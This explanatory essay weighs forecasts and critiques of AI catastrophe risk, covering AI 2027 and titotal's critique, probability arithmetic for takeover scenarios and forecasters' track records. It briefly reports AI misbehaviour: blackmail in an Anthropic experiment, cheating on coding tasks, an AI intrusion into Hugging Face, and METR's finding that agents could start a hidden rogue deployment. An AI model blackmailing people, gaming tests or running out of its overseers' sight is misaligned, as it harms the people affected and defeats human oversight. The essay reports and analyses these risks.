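These tests and incidents are good evidence that AI can break into computer networks and sometimes does harmful things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that it could wipe out humanity or take permanent control. In early 2026 METR examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. Such a group would still have to avoid discovery, survive attempts to shut it down and gain power over much more than computers. In the attack on Hugging Face, the company removed the intruder after a weekend.

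A simplified calculation shows how far the evidence can take us. Suppose that a catastrophe requires AI that can break into well-defended systems, that such AI then turns against people on a large scale, and that people then fail to stop it. A listener gives these steps chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%

If the tests then convince the listener that AI can certainly break into such systems, the first number becomes 1 and the result doubles to 2%. For a more pessimistic listener, who agrees about the first two steps but gives people only a 20% chance of stopping the AI, the same tests raise the estimate from 8% to 16%. The two estimates still differ by a factor of eight because the listeners disagree about how likely people would be to stop a hostile AI much more capable than any that exists today.

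## Weighing people who forecast against people who criticise forecasts

No test can yet measure whether people could stop a hostile AI far more capable than today's, so readers have to rely on someone's judgement. Some of the people they listen to make forecasts, and others criticise those forecasts. A critic who finds a mistake in a forecast has not necessarily made a forecast of their own.

Speakers in this dispute do four different things. Suppose somebody warns a town about its river:

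| What the speaker does | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| States what will happen and why | "The river will flood the town in April, because the snow is deep and the dam's gate is stuck." | That a flood is likely, if the reasons are good |
| Finds fault with an argument | "Engineers repaired the gate last week." | That this argument doesn't show a flood is likely |
| Offers a rival forecast | "The river will stay a metre below its banks, because the snow will melt slowly." | That a flood is unlikely, if the reasons are good |
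| Attacks the speaker | "You sell flood insurance." | That listeners should check before taking the speaker's word |

The critic who mentions the gate has refuted one argument, but deep snow could still flood the town. Refuting an argument removes its support for the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. To show that the town is safe, the critic would have to make claims about the snow and the banks, and those could turn out to be wrong too. The remark about insurance doesn't refute the forecast either, because a motive affects only how much to trust the speaker's word.

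### What each side deserves credit for

Forecasters deserve credit for saying what will happen and by when, because they risk looking foolish in a way that people who only point out flaws do not. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled to find eminent analysts disagreeing about how the cold war was going. Tetlock later collected tens of thousands of experts' predictions and scored them. On average the experts barely beat random guessing, and they did worse than simple rules that continued existing trends. In later tournaments, he found a small group with unusually accurate records, whom he called superforecasters.

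Governments also need some expectation of the future. An official deciding whether to require outside evaluators inside AI companies relies on a forecast either way.

Critics deserve credit even if they make no forecast of their own, because they can find an error without one. A pupil can see that a sum is wrong without knowing the right answer. If critics always had to supply a replacement forecast, they would have to ignore real mistakes or make up numbers. The burden of proof also lies with whoever makes a claim, since otherwise anyone could invent a danger and demand that everybody else disprove it.

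Nate Soares has the burden of proof when he says that superintelligence will kill everyone. So does Donald Trump when he says that the danger is a hoax, and so does Yann LeCun when he says that engineers will make AI safe gradually. A person who says only "you haven't shown that" doesn't have this burden, but hasn't given anyone a reason to feel safe.

How much proof we should ask for depends on what we plan to do. A town facing a 5% chance of a flood might buy sandbags, but it wouldn't move everyone to another valley. Likewise, an argument too weak to justify banning advanced AI may be strong enough to justify testing it.

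### Five likely steps make an unlikely story

People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high as the first's, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

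A story of AI catastrophe might need five steps:

1. AI becomes better than people at AI research.
2. That research soon produces a superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence pursues goals its makers did not intend.
4. Nobody stops it before it has gained a great deal of power.
5. It uses that power in a way that kills people or leaves them permanently powerless.

Suppose a listener gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is

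0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

The story is probably false even though each step is likely. The result also depends heavily on how likely each step is. It would be 59% if each step were 90% likely, and 3% if each were 50% likely.

A critic can misuse this arithmetic by multiplying in details that the outcome doesn't need. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team made itself specify its imaginary AIs' exact goals, though it thought those goals perhaps 10% or 20% likely. If the critic multiplied 15% by 33%, the result would be about 5%. That might be a fair estimate for the exact story, but it is too low for catastrophe, because an AI with different goals could be just as dangerous.

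Another way to get too low an answer is to forget that several routes can lead to the same place. Suppose a superintelligence could bring about catastrophe by acting on its own, by serving a person who wants to seize power, or by gradually taking over decisions that people can't take back. If each route has the same chance as the last three steps above, 0.8³ or 51%, and the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.49³, or 12%. The first two steps together have a 64% chance, so the chance of catastrophe is

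0.64 × 0.88 = 57%

If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the figure would be between 33% and 57%. These numbers are invented, but the two mistakes are common. People who believe a scenario tend to forget how many steps must succeed for the harm to occur, while people who doubt it tend to assume that one failed step would prevent the harm altogether.

### AI 2027 and its sharpest critic

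In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took a greater risk of being proved wrong than almost any other forecasters. They described the coming years in detail, wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy, and promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. They also told readers that their scenario was one of many possible futures.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander cited the team's forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo had written a blog post in 2021 predicting the years up to 2026, and Alexander thought a reader could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Alexander was promoting his own project, but the post is public, so anyone can check it.

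Many readers misunderstood the title of AI 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at almost all intellectual work, but not that it would probably happen by then. If the chance is 20% in 2027 and slightly lower in each following year, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come later. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave even odds of it happening, was 2028 when the scenario appeared.

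In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the calculations behind these dates. It looked at how the team predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The calculation used time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

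The team started with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. In one version of the model, to which it gave about 40% of the probability, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve has AI completing infinitely long tasks after 45 months, whatever the starting time horizon. When a Reddit user changed that starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

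titotal found other problems. The team had fitted a curve to scores on a set of AI research tasks, but its simulation didn't use the result. A graph that Alexander had called the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model. titotal then drew six curves that somebody could defend as fitting the data, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

titotal endorsed none of the six and wrote, "I am not going to propose an alternate model." That is a legitimate choice. The criticism shows that the calculations gave little support to a date around 2027, and it would show this even if superhuman coders had arrived the next morning. titotal did make one forecast in passing, that AI would not improve itself explosively through better software alone. The post gave no real argument for this, so it deserves no more trust than any other bare prediction.

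Lifland and Kokotajlo replied under the post. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the mistakes and promised corrections, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They called their model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. That is a reason to consult the model, but it may still be too poor to rely on.

Other readers defended the forecasters. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but argued that imperfect models are still useful, and described running the team's simulation with the strange growth curve switched almost completely off. Anyone could do the same because the team had published its code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title, which has no bearing on whether the curve reaches infinity. It also argued that titotal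 sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, which is a real disagreement over method.

Critics can help forecasters choose better dates without offering any of their own. The exchange seems to have changed at least one forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median for human-level AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model.

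Kokotajlo's median has moved much further. By the project's reconstruction, it was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Newspapers reported the last change as an expert delaying doomsday, and some exaggerated the delay by comparing his old most likely year with his new median. His median had still moved later, and he had grounds for the change. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% when more data came in.

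Then progress began to run ahead of the forecasts. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do better research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

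They admitted that even the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. The admission is honest, but the error is a reason to be wary of the model. They looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. Their new dates also rest on several simpler extrapolations, which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But their most important piece of evidence is METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

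### The sceptics' forecast

Unlike titotal, who declined to make a rival forecast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one in *AI as Normal Technology*, alongside their criticism. They expect people to stay in control of AI. They also expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies, laws and habits change slowly even when inventions come quickly, so rapid upheaval would prove them wrong.

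Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption has done fairly well so far. Todd (2026) acknowledges in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. AI's successes in mathematics don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish between what a system can do and how quickly people put it to use. The speed-up at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with their forecast, because AI companies have adopted AI very quickly in their own work, and theirs is the one industry where fast adoption could produce still more capable AI.

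The arithmetic used for the five steps also applies to calm forecasts. Suppose AI stays normal only if adoption remains slow, methods of control keep up with new systems, and no government or company recklessly abandons those methods. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 73%. If any of them fails, the future would differ from the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though it wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic.

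### Can anything count against the fear?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is false. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make unfalsifiable claims in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that people accuse them of destroying the world.

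Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce creatures who love ice cream, and they think nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful. They think it will probably want something strange, and kill everyone as a side effect of getting it. They don't find it reassuring that today's chatbots are friendly, because companies train them to seem friendly.

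Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Generosity or a plot to poison everybody would explain the cookies, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence. They also reject the comparison with evolution, which can shape a brain only through a small set of genes. Training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network, so they think it resembles a child learning from its culture and that the results should be easier to predict.

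Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from real systems, including blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that these are human vices, not alien ones. One reader replied that a superintelligence wouldn't need alien wishes to be dangerous, since people's own wishes conflict. That is a good reply, because a superintelligence with Hitler's wishes would be dangerous too.

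Another reader argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until a system is capable enough to get away with it. If so, good behaviour today is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an AI that will become dangerous has a 90% chance of behaving well in an early test, and one that will stay safe has a 99% chance. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate of danger should lower it to 9% after good behaviour and raise it to 53% after bad behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore fairly treat good behaviour as weak evidence, as long as it slightly lowers their estimate of the danger.

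A better complaint is about their record. Barnett and colleagues point out that the two men foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI with today's abilities friendly. When both happened, the two men said their theory had always allowed for them. If people explain every result only afterwards, listeners have little reason to trust their next explanation.

The Mechanize essay also forecasts that engineers will make AI safe by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. It predicts a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, is hard to switch off but unable to conquer the world. The attack on Hugging Face fits this account, as it fits LeCun's. But the forecast is hard to test where it matters most, because only a failure that nobody could correct would clearly refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast has the same problem, since only a superintelligence that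 spared us would clearly refute it.

### Who has been right so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts saw far more danger than the superforecasters did, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the two groups still disagreed after debating in teams for prize money.

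By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' forecasts with what happened. The last two rows of the table show the probabilities the groups gave to results that AI achieved, so higher numbers are better.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
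| Median chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Average probability given to AI's actual results on four tests | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts, but the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect too much of the technology they study, and that tendency may have made the experts' AI forecasts more accurate by chance.

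Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple program that continued existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so a reader would do better to combine many forecasts than to rely on one forecaster.

Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion about AI in October 2026, when he scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company heads had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

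The largest miss was in mathematical research. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI's solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of success. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", which was itself a forecast and turned out to be wrong.

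Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers group with roots in effective altruism, and he chose which predictions to score. Other scorecards gave different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had sometimes overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by August, only one of which had come true. The failures included Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

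These scorecards can all be right because they cover different kinds of predictions. A site that collects the most attention-grabbing ones will include many that were too bold, since famous people's dramatic dates have often been too early. A panel that has to estimate dozens of test scores will make many cautious guesses, and typical forecasters' numbers have often been too low.

Critics also use single failures to dismiss everything a person says. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses that mistake against today's warnings. The mistake is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's timelines, especially for AI replacing workers, but a much weaker reason to doubt his argument that a more capable being would be hard to control.

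For the same reason, being right about test scores is little reason to trust a forecaster about extinction. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the future was. That might change as more questions are settled, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and those tested closely related skills. But the two kinds of question also require different knowledge. A forecaster who underestimated AI should now expect superintelligence sooner, but an AI's gold medal in mathematics is almost no evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have or whether people could stop it.

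People can agree about test scores and still disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and the founders of Mechanize differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Even perfect predictions of next year's scores would therefore not settle their dispute.

### Reading the four kinds in real texts

The best-known statements in the dispute mix forecasts, criticism and personal attacks. In his September essay, Dario Amodei forecast that between March and September 2027 a swarm of AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet, and he gave his reasons. But this is a forecast about capability, so if no takeover happened, someone would still have to test what the systems can do to find out whether he was wrong.

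Trump's word "HOAX" implies that AI will not take over, but he gave no reasons for that forecast in that remark. He was more specific when he suggested that regulation would bankrupt AI companies. If Congress passed strict rules, we could see whether the companies survived.

In the same essay, Amodei also criticises the 2023 proposal to pause AI, which he says made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster, because people's choices change the odds. This is a useful criticism of forecasters on every side, because a single number for the chance of doom includes a guess about what governments and companies will do, and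 people who read the number may do something else.

Alexander's essay on corporate plots is almost entirely criticism. If he is right, the accusers have no good argument that companies invented the danger, but that doesn't show the danger is real. He makes only one small forecast, that researchers would probably express more concern now than in the 2024 survey.

Each side also attacks speakers. Trump called Amodei a "perfect little angel". Alexander lists the worries of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then adds in brackets that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. He leaves readers to draw the conclusion, though he tells them in the same essay not to infer a plot from a motive. Barnett and colleagues write that the method of Yudkowsky and Soares is "more theology than science". They explain that they mean it is untestable, which criticises the argument, but the word "theology"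 also makes the two men sound like preachers. Amodei later complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) of "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and said that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top.

A critic can also substantially agree with the person he attacks. Karpf doesn't want Amodei to have so much power over AI, but he agrees that commercial competition can make serious harm more likely, and calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Labelling one man a believer and the other a sceptic would hide the fact that they predict some of the same problems.

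### Comparing like with like

Anyone can make either side look foolish by choosing its worst speaker. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise and Soares gave a talk, and contrasts them with sceptics who think AI is practically useless. A reader who compares those sceptics with Kokotajlo, who puts dates on his forecasts and often revises them, will conclude that sceptics aren't serious. The same reader would conclude this about the worried people after comparing titotal's examination of the code with a YouTuber who got more views by putting "murder" in a title.

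A fairer comparison matches people doing the same thing. *AI 2027* should be compared with *AI as Normal Technology*, because both give reasons for their forecasts. titotal's critique should be compared with the best criticism of the sceptics, and Trump's insults with Amodei's remarks about quasi-religious doomers. We can then ask the same questions of each side, such as whether they gave a date, admitted mistakes and changed their minds when the evidence changed.

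One of the clearest comparisons is between two organisations that both worry about AI. Anthropic predicted that AI with roughly the abilities of the best human experts could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be proved clearly wrong by mid-2027, even though AI may by then have doubled the speed of research engineering at the leading companies. Both forecasts have a date, so readers can soon check them against what happens.
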